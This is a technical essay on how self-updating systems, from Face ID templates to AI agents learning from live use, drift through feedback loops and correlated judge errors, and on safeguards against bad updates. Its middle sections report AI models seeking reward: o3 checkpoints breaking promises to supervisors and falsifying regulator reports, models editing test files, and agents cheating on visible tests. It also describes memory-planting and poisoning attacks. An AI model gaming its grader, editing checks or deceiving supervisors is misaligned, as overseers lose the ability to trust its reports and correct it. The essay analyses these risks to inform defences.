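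Outside labels remove only part of the loop, because the system still determines what gets a label. A programmer can accept only suggestions that appear on the screen, and the support agent that learned to give refunds got no new scores for explanations once it stopped offering them. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, model this effect in a router, the part of a language model system that decides where to send each request. The current router determines which responses the system samples, and those responses shape the training data for the next router. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines a model feedback loop broadly enough to cover such cases, requiring only that training or validation data depend on decisions based on the model's earlier predictions.

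The premise therefore holds in a weaker form for agents with outside labels, because their earlier decisions still affect which mistakes can be corrected. These agents have one clear advantage over a template, because a test doesn't become easier to pass when the agent learns something wrong, whereas a template updated with a stranger's sample accepts strangers more readily. A human judge is somewhere in between, since an agent can learn to be persuasive.

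### A fact that settles what was right

A biometric system can't be certain who gave a sample, but there is a correct answer. Researchers know it in their experiments, so they can calculate a false acceptance rate. Some agent tasks also have a correct answer. For example, a bank's database either ends up in the correct state or doesn't, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof.

Much other work has no agreed right answer. Two experienced supervisors can know everything about an angry customer's case and still disagree about whether a reply was good. If they disagree about 10% of replies, their verdicts can't establish that the agent wrongly accepts only 1%. The operator can write down a standard and count whatever meets it as right. Error rates then become meaningful again, but they measure agreement with the standard, which may be poor.

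The standards an agent must follow can also change, whereas an old photograph still shows the same person. When a company shortens its refund period, a correct record in its agent's memory becomes wrong. Retraining on new data can handle such changes better than a memory that keeps everything. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), a mathematical study of repeated retraining, the starting model's influence fades even when the target keeps changing, as long as the model's effect on its data stays within a limit. However, the model may never settle, because the target may keep changing.

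### Data that do not depend on the system

In Kloft and Laskov's work, the owner's samples limit an attacker's progress because they keep pulling the template back. The template can influence which samples arrive, since an owner whom the phone rejects may take off a hat and try again, but it doesn't change the owner's face.

The comparison fails most seriously because an agent affects its own data much more than a template does. It writes the code that its later tasks build on and the records it later retrieves, and customers come to expect whatever it usually does.

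Hardt gives the strongest reason to think that the damage can be contained. Suppose the data for the next round are, on average,

αf* + βf

where f is the current model's prediction and f* is a stable signal, meaning a part of the outcome that the model does not influence. The numbers α and β give the strength of the signal and of the model's own influence. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video. The signal is the video's quality, and the model influences the outcome because the platform gives prominent places to videos with high predictions. A face template corresponds to β = 0.

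Each round of retraining replaces f with αf* + βf. If β lies between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at

αf*/(1 − β)

which is the signal multiplied by a constant. At β = 1 or above they don't settle. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions solves this. With a penalty of strength δ, the settling point becomes αf*/(1 + δ − β), and retraining reaches it whenever β is smaller in size than 1 + δ. Even a weak signal can therefore win against strong feedback. The sizes of the predictions may be wrong, but the platform would still rank the videos correctly.

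The guarantee doesn't cover a consistent bias. If the system's influence adds a constant b in every round, the result settles at (αf* + b)/(1 + δ − β). With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, the signal ends up at full strength, but a bias of 0.02 per round grows to 0.2. A penalty shrinks both by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce the bias relative to the signal. Without a penalty, the bias term is the v/g limit derived earlier for systems that learn from their own output, with β in place of 1 − g and b in place of v.

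A small experiment shows what can happen when a model trains with almost no independent signal. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the small chat model Qwen3.5-2B for 600 steps on scores from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers, without any criteria. Most of the 2,400 questions were about the model itself. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same questions in the same order, yet the resulting models differed widely. Some claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and another described its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, and the questions invited odd answers, but the variety is what one would expect when nothing outside the model corrects it.

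An operator may be able to estimate β from successive retrainings. In Hardt's model without a penalty, each change is β times the one before, so if one retraining shifts a prediction by 0.5 and the next by 0.4, β is 0.8. This works only while the signal and people's reactions stay the same. If customers' needs change between the two rounds, the ratio reflects that change as well as the agent's own influence.

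### Measuring how far a system has moved

The distance a face template has moved toward an attacker's face is a practical measure of risk, because at a certain point the system accepts the attacker. For an agent, there is no known distance at which the model goes from safe to unsafe.

The usual substitute is divergence from the original model, which compares the probabilities of its outputs before and after learning:

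divergence = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

Here q(y) is the original model's probability of giving output y, p(y) is the new model's, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The divergence is zero if these probabilities haven't changed. Its average over many requests can be a misleading measure of danger. Suppose that on one request in a thousand, a model that used to refuse 99% of the time now refuses only 50% of the time. That request has a divergence of 1.61, but it adds only 0.0016 to the average. If the model also chooses one of two harmless phrasings 60% of the time instead of 50%, on every request, that adds 0.020. The change in phrasing therefore adds about twelve times as much to the average as the loss of refusals.

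A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, could reveal what it has recently learned, which a single distance can't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject strongly biases these activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from the biases. But live use covers many subjects at once, so its traces may be much harder to read.

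Gradual changes in an agent's goals are even harder to measure. Arike, Donoway and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent's behavior can change only subtly as its goals shift.

Even with a good measure, the usual error bars would be too narrow. Gao and colleagues split a retrained model's error into chance variation in its latest data and error inherited from the earlier models that shaped those data. Conventional confidence regions include only the first part. In their tests, the share of these regions that contained the point where retraining would settle was much lower than the stated confidence level.

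A program can count the changed lines in a memory file, but the count is a poor measure of their effect, since one wrong record can matter more than a thousand harmless ones.

### Damage to one user or to everyone

An attacker who wants to get into a thousand phones has to poison a thousand templates. The simple face matcher that Biggio and colleagues attacked took 10 to 20 samples per victim, so the attacker would need access to every phone and would have to get 10,000 to 20,000 samples accepted. A private agent memory gives similar protection, but shared weights do not, because one successful attack affects everyone who uses the model.

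Sharing also has an advantage because honest users outnumber the attacker. One hostile user among 10,000 equally active ones supplies only 0.01% of the data, whereas a thief supplies all the samples on a stolen phone. But the poisoned ratings in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues suggest that this dilution helps only if the honest users' data are about the same subject as the attack.

Accidental errors spread the same way, and they can be harder to trace than errors in a template. An owner whose phone keeps rejecting them knows that something is wrong with the template, but a person who gets bad advice from a shared model has no reason to connect it with ratings that strangers gave weeks earlier. The operator, however, can compare complaints from many users and repair one model for all of them.

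### A learner that responds to its grader

A template is an average, so although an attacker may know the update threshold, the template can't use that information to change its behavior. A language model, however, can describe how developers train language models, and it may act on that information.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI, tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to see in ordinary use because a model that follows its grader behaves like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

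The researchers therefore made the grader's and users' preferences conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which said that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

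The team applied this to four checkpoints, which are versions saved at different stages of training, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Results changed comparatively little across checkpoints when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

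Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents claim the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents claim the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it had seen any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time. The claim that honesty would earn the reward is what changed its behavior. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

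This is strong evidence for the checkpoints tested, but they come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. On 4 December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear when the method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Apparently, reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so.

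#### How a tendency spreads in training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published a day earlier by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all kinds of tasks, while a trick that works on only one kind earns nothing on the others.

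*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for one common training method. In each batch, a behavior gains weight in proportion to

(share of attempts that show it) × (its average advantage in reward)

If two behaviors have the same advantage, one found in 10% of attempts gains ten times as much per batch as one found in 1%. A rewarded behavior therefore spreads slowly at first and then faster, until it appears in most attempts and little advantage remains. This pattern resembles the way errors reinforce themselves in a biometric gallery.

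Training can also reinforce a behavior that accompanies reward without causing it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked three internal features of a model during training on mathematics and found that a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it later rose or fell. A model can thus pick up habits that suit its grader without representing the grader. Cursor's Composer may have learned to issue broken commands this way.

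#### What this means after release

None of these studies measured a model that keeps learning from its users. They show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, and that common, well-rewarded behaviors spread. A live loop such as Cursor's also uses rewards, so the same pressures should be present, but nobody has shown how strong they are. The updates there may be smaller, and the grader is partly a crowd of people who disagree with one another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 study, recommends looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after release, two periods that overlap for a model that trains on live use.

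The studies provide even less evidence about agents that learn through memory while their weights stay fixed. But an agent can respond to information about its grader without any training. In Vaid's experiments, many more agents cheated after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests.

Biometric theory has one answer to this problem, because Kloft and Laskov already assumed an attacker who knows the update rule. A cautious designer could count the agent's own output as part of the attacker's share. If a share g of the data is independent and always gets in, the attacker's share becomes 1 − g and the expected displacement can reach

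(1 − g)/g

The limit is one radius when g = 50% and nine radii when g = 10%. The earlier limits, for neutral output and an attacker who supplies 1% of the data, were 0.02 and 0.1 radii. The limit for a real agent probably lies between these extremes, which are too far apart for the bound to give much practical guidance.

### Four systems compared

The table applies the premises to four simplified designs. The speaker profile is a record of one person's voice, which a voice assistant updates with the speech it accepts. The spam filter uses word statistics, serves a whole company and retrains on its own sorting decisions. The coding and support agents each serve many customers with one set of weights, which the operator trains on test results or satisfaction scores.

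| Premise | Speaker profile | Spam filter | Coding agent | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance supplies the label | Yes | Yes | No, tests do | No, customers do |
| An outside fact settles what was right | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Rarely |
| Honest data do not depend on the system | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Someone can measure movement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Damage stays with one user | Yes | No | No | No |
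| The learner does not respond to its grader | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The speaker profile is a biometric template, so the bounds apply with little change. People may speak more clearly to an assistant that keeps failing to recognise them, so their samples depend slightly on the system. A sibling with a similar voice is a bigger concern, because one other person can supply a large share of a household's speech.

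The spam filter is close to the web monitor that Kloft and Laskov studied. If it puts a bank's notices in the spam folder and learns from that decision, it will sort the next notices the same way, and few recipients will see them and object. Whether a message is spam usually has a clear answer, although some people want a newsletter that others consider junk. Spammers react to the filter, but the theory already treats them as attackers. The main difference from a template is that one mistake affects the whole company.

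Tests break the loop for the coding agent only as long as the agent can't change them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models with rewards for passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files. An edited test is no better than the agent's own verdict on its work. Højmark and colleagues found that, after this training, the average effect of the grader's supposed preference on the models' use of one coding style had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. If the agent can't change the tests, the biometric results are most relevant to what the tests miss, such as an insecure habit that passes every time and spreads through the agent's later work.

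The support agent is the least like a template. Once customers learn that it gives refunds easily, more of them will ask for one and rate it highly for agreeing, so its behavior changes the requests and ratings it learns from. Biometric research can explain how one approved mistake leads to others, but the error rates and bounds from that research don't apply to this agent, because satisfied customers may move it further from correct behavior instead of back toward it.

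## Safeguards that check what may be learned

A bad update is easiest to stop before the system learns from it. This requires evidence that the system's decision was correct, and checks differ in how much of that evidence comes from outside the system. A stricter update threshold adds no outside evidence. A passcode, a second biometric trait or a second model adds some, and a test result or a careful reviewer can add much more.

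### A stricter update threshold

A strict update threshold takes almost no extra work and keeps out most accidental errors, although it also rejects many of the owner's samples. But it relies only on the system's own score, so it protects less once a template has moved towards a stranger. An attacker who knows the threshold can also prepare samples to pass it, as the 2012 attack on face templates showed.

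The equivalent safeguard for a language model is to train it only on answers it gives with high confidence, such as those that most of its samples agree on. This filters out low-confidence errors but keeps high-confidence ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions and found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes chose the same wrong option. Their average confidence in those shared errors was about 0.85 and 0.78 out of 1, so a cut-off at 0.7 would probably have kept many of them. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, but the result is consistent with the majority-vote experiments, in which all of a collapsed model's samples agreed.

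The strict threshold can also be used for agents, with the same limits it has in biometrics. It helps prevent accidents, but it can't catch an error that the system is sure of.

### A passcode as the label

Re-authentication means that a person proves their identity in another way before the system learns from a sample. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two kinds of update in Face ID, and only one of them works like this:

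- After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new face data if their quality is good enough. It uses them for a limited number of further matches and then discards them.
- After a failed match that came close, Face ID takes another capture if the person enters the passcode straight away, and adds it to the enrolled data. It discards the addition after a limited number of matches, when the user stops matching against it, or when someone resets Face ID.

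The first kind of update is self-update in which the learned data expires. In the second, the passcode confirms that the face is the owner's, so the system can learn from a face it has just refused. This addresses self-update's tendency to learn mainly what it already has on file. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* gives the example of an owner who shaves off a full beard.

Apple's other products rely more on the match itself. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, Touch ID adds to its map of a fingerprint as people use it, and Optic ID, the iris recognition system on the Vision Pro headset, updates its template after every successful authentication, which is the simplest form of self-update. By contrast, Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* tells people who have trouble signing in with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, to use a PIN or password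 and then select "Improve recognition", which adds another face template.

| System | When it adds data | Evidence that the data are the owner's |
|---|---|---|
| Face ID, after a match | When the capture is good enough | The match |
| Face ID, after a near miss | When the passcode follows at once | The passcode and a partial match |
| Touch ID | As people use the sensor | The match |
| Optic ID | After every successful authentication | The match |
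| Windows Hello face recognition | When a user asks for another scan | The user's existing access to the account |

Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* recommends extra enrolments for people who sometimes wear certain glasses or whose faces have changed a lot. Neither Microsoft guide mentions automatic updates from ordinary sign-ins, so Windows Hello, as documented, is closer to repeated enrolment than to self-update.

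Apple had already published its rule when Orrù and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no real face verification product with self-update. Apple's *FaceID Security Guide* describes the rule in nearly the same words as Apple uses today, and MacRumors covered the new guide in September 2017 in *Apple Shares In-Depth Security Info on Face ID in New White Paper*. The 2019 claim was therefore wrong as stated. A narrower claim about the traditional algorithm may still hold, because that algorithm keeps every accepted sample indefinitely, whereas Face ID discards its additions.

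#### Relatives who came to unlock an iPhone X

A case from November 2017 suggests that a correct passcode does not reliably confirm that the face just scanned belongs to the phone's owner. A man set up Face ID on his iPhone X and then filmed his brother unlocking it. MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) reports the brothers' later explanation that Face ID had at first refused the second brother, and began to accept him only after they had entered the passcode several times following failed attempts. BGR's *Video Of Face ID Failing To Tell Brothers Apart Is Actually Misleading* gives the same account and argues that the software behaved as designed.

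Apple's rule explains this case well. The brother's face was similar enough to the owner's to count as a near miss, and when someone then entered the passcode, the phone treated the face as the owner's. But a correct passcode shows only that somebody knows it. A brother who knows it can open the phone anyway, so the mistake gives him little at first. However, his face might still open the phone after the owner withdraws permission and changes the passcode, since Apple doesn't list a passcode change among the events that discard the added data.

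The other case is harder to explain. A ten-year-old boy unlocked his mother's phone within a split second of looking at it, according to iPhone in Canada's *Video Shows 10-Year Old Bypassing Face ID on Mom's iPhone X* (2017). 9to5Mac's *Mother shows how her iPhone X can be unlocked* gives accidental training through the passcode as the most likely cause, but the family told WIRED that this had not happened. At WIRED's suggestion, the mother enrolled her face again, and the phone then refused her son. A few hours later she enrolled again indoors at night, as she had originally. The boy got in on his third and sixth tries, and could then unlock the phone consistently.

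That sequence looks more like a false acceptance followed by self-update. Enrolment in poor light may have produced a template that the boy's face could sometimes match, and each match could then have added his data for a while. The passcode need not have been involved, because Face ID requires it after five failures and the boy had failed only four times by his sixth try. Still, somebody may have entered it anyway, and a single family's test can't settle the question.

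IAPP's *Child raises security concerns with Apple's Face ID* reports that Apple did not comment on the boy's case but pointed to its documentation. The documentation warns that the odds of a false match are different for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, and recommends that anyone concerned use a passcode. This warning accounts for the first wrong match but doesn't address what the phone learns from it.

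After a near miss, Face ID learns from the new face only if it is similar to the owner's and the person then enters the right code. Few strangers meet either condition. Within a family, though, the people who look most like the owner are also the most likely to know the code, so a relative can meet both.

#### What a confirmation step would do for an agent

An agent could ask its user to confirm a new memory on a separate screen before storing it. This would block attacks in which a web page plants a memory without the user's knowledge, if the screen shows the exact text and the user reads it. It would not stop a hostile user of a shared memory, who can log in and confirm like anyone else. It also would not help when a customer sincerely approves an undeserved refund.

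Re-authenticating a user is enough to label a biometric sample correctly, because the label is the user's identity. When a user approves a lesson for an agent, re-authentication can check only whether the user has the authority to approve it, not whether the lesson is right.

### A second trait as the label

Co-update uses a match on one trait to label a sample of another. For example, if a fingerprint clearly matches, the system can add the face picture taken at the same time to the owner's gallery, even if the face scored poorly.

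*Capturing Large Intra-Class Variations of Biometric Data by Template Co-Updating* (Rattani, Marcialis and Roli, 2008) compared co-update with self-update. Co-update did better when the enrolled templates represented later samples poorly, as happens when capture conditions are uncontrolled. When the enrolled templates represented later samples well, the two methods performed about equally.

A related study by the same group, which Giot and colleagues summarise, suggests why. It used 50 face and fingerprint samples from each of 40 people, collected over a year and a half. Some people's samples formed separate clusters that were too far apart for self-update to get from one to another. Co-update can cross such a gap because the two traits need not change at the same time, as when someone shaves off a beard and their fingerprint stays the same.

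Co-update lets a match on one trait update the templates for both, so the system learns from more samples. A wrongly accepted fingerprint therefore also adds a stranger's face to the gallery. Apple's *About Touch ID advanced security technology* gives the chance of a false fingerprint match as 1 in 50,000. If a system used such a sensor to label faces, 1 in 50,000 attempts by strangers could corrupt the face template, even if their faces looked nothing like the owner's. Requiring both traits to match would be safer, but the system would then lose the poorly matching samples that make co-update useful.

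Giot and colleagues tried to get some of the same benefit from typing rhythm alone. Their hybrid system combines the scores of two templates for each person. In the version that ranked best, each sample the system learns from replaces the oldest sample in one template's gallery and is added to the other's without replacing anything. But they expect the two scores to be highly correlated, since both describe the same typing. The hybrid makes better use of each sample, but it doesn't add evidence about who typed it.

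Some pairings made matters worse. When the researchers paired a growing gallery with a fixed template and used the better of the two scores, the system learned from more impostor samples than any other version they tried.

For an agent, the second source is usually another model that judges its work. The more often the two models make the same mistakes, the more the judge resembles a second template of the same typing rather than a fingerprint that labels a face.

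### What two checks are worth together

Suppose a system learns from an item only if two checks both pass it, and each check lets through 1% of errors. If the checks fail independently, together they let through 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If they fail on the same items, they let through 1%, the same as one check alone.

Most pairs fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula:

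both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated. The result can never exceed the smaller error rate. For two checks that each pass 1% of errors, the formula gives the following.

| Correlation between errors | Errors that pass both checks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.26 | 0.27% |
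| 0.56 | 0.56% |
| 1 | 1% |

If the errors of two checks have a correlation of only 0.1, about 11 times as many errors get past both checks as would if they were independent. At error rates this low, nearly all the shared errors come from the correlation, so a claim that two checks are independent needs measurement to support it.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are discouraging because they show that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two of the 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian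 Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A judge from a different company may still share many of the errors it is meant to catch. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but that accurate models share many errors even when different companies built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

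Gorbett and colleagues measured how much the remedy helps, using 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They read each model's judgment from its internal activations with a simple classifier called a probe. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would do better to measure particular pairs than to choose a judge by its maker.

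#### Adding more judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine models from seven families on a panel and converted their average correlation into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With k = 9 judges and ρ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, this figure approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would add little. Requiring unanimity, the strictest threshold a panel can have, still let errors through. The nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on only 90.9% of those.

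A panel also can't pick a right answer that none of its members gives. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%. An independent model would be expected to solve at least some of these. Chen also shows that the average correlation between pairs of models doesn't indicate how often all the models fail together.

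#### The value of a second strong judge

The most recent figures on shared errors among AI judges come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested how well models pick the better of two answers. Three strong judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Weaker open models were right 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the strong models.

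The table applies the formula to these figures for 1,000 comparisons. It shows the effect of adding a second judge if the system keeps only verdicts on which both agree.

| Who must agree | Wrong verdicts kept | Right verdicts kept | Share of kept verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong judge alone | 80 | 920 | 8.0% |
| Two strong judges, if independent | 6 | 846 | 0.8% |
| Two strong judges, as measured | 48 | 888 | 5.1% |
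| A strong and a weaker judge, as measured | 36 | 616 | 5.5% |

A second strong judge removes 40% of the wrong verdicts, whereas an independent one would remove 92%. The weaker judge removes more wrong verdicts, but it also discards so many correct ones that the remaining data are no cleaner.

The difference can decide whether errors die out. In the earlier example of an agent that copies its own stored work, R was 10 × 0.2 × the share of wrong results that the evaluator saves. The second strong judge approves 60% of wrong results, so R is 1.2 and errors multiply. An independent judge that approved 8% would lower R to 0.16, so errors would die out.

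#### Two biases that matter for learning

Judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues found this for all nine judges they tested, even after controlling for the accuracy of the models being judged. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate. A learner that trains on a judge's approvals may therefore grow more like the judge, and their errors would become more alike with every round. These experiments did not follow a learner over repeated rounds, so the size of that effect is unknown.

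Kim and colleagues found a second bias in judges that rely on their own answers. Such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. It also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. If an agent became more accurate than its judge, the judge would reject some of the agent's best work. Similarly, a strict threshold in a biometric system rejects the samples that could improve a template most.

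Co-update works for agents only if the second source fails for different reasons than the agent does. A second model usually doesn't meet this condition. A bank's transaction record, used to check what an agent told a customer, comes closer to meeting it.

### Tests that run the work

A program can settle some questions directly, for example by running code to check whether it passes a test. Biometrics has no equivalent, because no program can determine whose face was in front of the camera.

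Tests can catch errors that models share. In Chen's experiments, all the models failed on the same 7.9% of coding tasks. A vote among them would have chosen a wrong program each time, but running the programs revealed every failure. Checking also helped in the memory experiments by Xiong and colleagues, where all three agents did best when they saved only work that matched the true answer.

The main drawback is the work of writing tests, which someone has to do for each new kind of task. An agent could reduce that work, but if it has misunderstood the request, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the test. A faulty test can be worse than no test. Vaid's experiments included one test that no correct program could pass, so a system that learned from code that passed it would have learned only from programs that cheated.

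Tests also miss problems their writers didn't think to check for, such as insecure code that gives the right output. They work well for AI agents as a check on the results they measure, as long as the agent can't edit them.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Some mistakes show up only after the task is over. For example, a programmer might remove a faulty change a week later, or an auditor might reverse a payment. An operator can therefore hold new examples in a buffer for a waiting period before the agent learns from them.

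The benefit of waiting before an agent learns from its results depends on how many mistakes people report during the wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of an agent's results are wrong, that people report 40% of the wrong ones within 30 days, and that nobody reports a correct one. Of every 1,000 results, 20 wrong ones are removed, which leaves 30 wrong ones among 980, or 3.1%. If people report 80% within 90 days, the share falls to 1.0%, but the agent has to wait three months to learn from any result. At 200 tasks a day, 18,000 results would be waiting at any time. If the company changed its refund rules during the wait, the agent would still be learning from results based on the old rules.

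Silence is also a biased signal. A customer who was wrongly refused a refund will complain, but one who was wrongly given a refund will probably keep quiet. Waiting longer would not correct the second kind of error, and the agent would gradually learn to give too many refunds.

Face ID has a form of delayed check, because it discards face data added after a passcode entry if the user stops matching that data. But if the wrong person keeps using the phone, their face will continue to match, and the wrong data will stay until the limit is reached. A later outcome helps to check what the system learned only if wrong data would have led to a different outcome.

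### Human review before learning

Giot and colleagues' guarantee that supervised updating lets in no impostor data assumes that the operator makes no mistakes. There is little evidence on how well real operators do, and *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* only simulated an operator by random selection. Orrù and colleagues point out that earlier self-update methods were not guaranteed to do better than a supervisor who selects samples at set intervals. They present their own method as overcoming the problem of manual updating.

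A fallible reviewer can still be very useful. If a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong results in the earlier example, R is 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Each accidental error then leads to about 1.7 wrong records, including the first, and the growth stops. People also appear to share fewer errors than models do. On Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison favours people somewhat, because human annotators' majority view defined the right answers.

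The volume of data makes it hard for people to review what a system learns from. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing one day's tasks takes 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in an eight-hour day. Cursor's coding agent learns from billions of tokens of live use, too many for anyone to read.

#### Choosing what to review

Sending people only the cases on which two models disagree can save effort. In the example with two strong judges, a reviewer would read about 65 verdicts in 1,000 and find 32 of the first judge's 80 errors. The reviewer would never see the other 48, because both judges made them.

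Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. The set can contain some errors. In a test with ten judges (five open models, each with two kinds of prompt), deliberately making 1% to 10% of the reference labels wrong raised the estimated average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. A random sample of 100 verdicts on which both strong judges agreed would contain about five errors on average. Finding them would show the operator that agreement can't be trusted, but errors outside the sample would remain.

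Gorbett and colleagues offer two ways to find more of these shared errors. The simpler one is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It can't expose the rest, in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

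The other method trains a detector on the models' activations to rank claims the models agree on by how suspicious they look. On familiar data, it ranked a shared error above a correct claim 82% of the time. On new datasets, this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that meets new kinds of work would often face unfamiliar data, so the detector could help order a reviewer's queue but could not replace the reviewer.

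Reviewing the rules an agent learns instead of its tasks reduces the work much further. If the agent proposes 20 new rules a day, a reviewer can read them all in 40 minutes. But a rule can look sensible even if the agent learned it from tasks that went wrong, and several harmless rules can be dangerous together. So the reviewer needs to see the evidence for each rule and the existing rules it will join.

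Human review carries over well to agents that learn a modest number of written rules, but poorly to agents that train their weights on everything they do. Review matters more for the second kind, because nobody can later delete an individual bad example from the weights.

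## Safeguards that detect, limit and undo bad updates

Some bad updates will get past any check made before learning, but an operator can still detect the damage, limit it and undo it. All three require something to compare the updated system with, such as test examples, an earlier state of the system or data that updates cannot change.

### Stopping updates when errors rise

After a system updates, hold-out monitoring tests it on a hold-out set of labelled examples that are never used for training. If errors rise above a limit, the system returns to an earlier safe state and stops learning for a while. Kloft and Laskov would use this method to enforce the cap on false alarms that they assume in one of their bounds.

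Kloft and Laskov tested a false-alarm limit on a web-traffic detector that wrongly flagged about 0.1% of normal requests. During simulated attacks, they measured its false-alarm rate on 500 requests that it never learned from, and chose 0.5% as a limit that would not keep bothering the administrator. At that limit, the third false alarm in 500 requests would stop the updates. A detector with its usual 0.1% rate would reach three by chance about 1.4% of the time. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate reliably before learning from it.

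A busy website collects enough data for a hold-out set, but a phone doesn't. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a biometric login has no such set for its user. A designer could keep back some enrolment pictures, but ten would be too few. If a poisoned template rejected 10% of the owner's pictures, all ten would still pass 35% of the time. The pictures would also go out of date, and the template might eventually reject them because it had correctly adapted to changes in the owner's face.

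Even a large hold-out set would do little to detect an attack that adds to the owner's record without replacing it, because such an attack barely raises false rejections. Testing the template on strangers' faces would not help much either, because the altered template accepts hardly any more strangers than before, apart from the attacker.

#### Frozen tests for agents

Agent developers can write thousands of tests once and run them on every new version, as Cursor does when it checks its coding agent for regressions. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for comparing deployed language model systems, recommend testing behavior across updates because an update can silently change what developers had already validated. They also set hard limits on severe failures, so better average performance cannot offset them.

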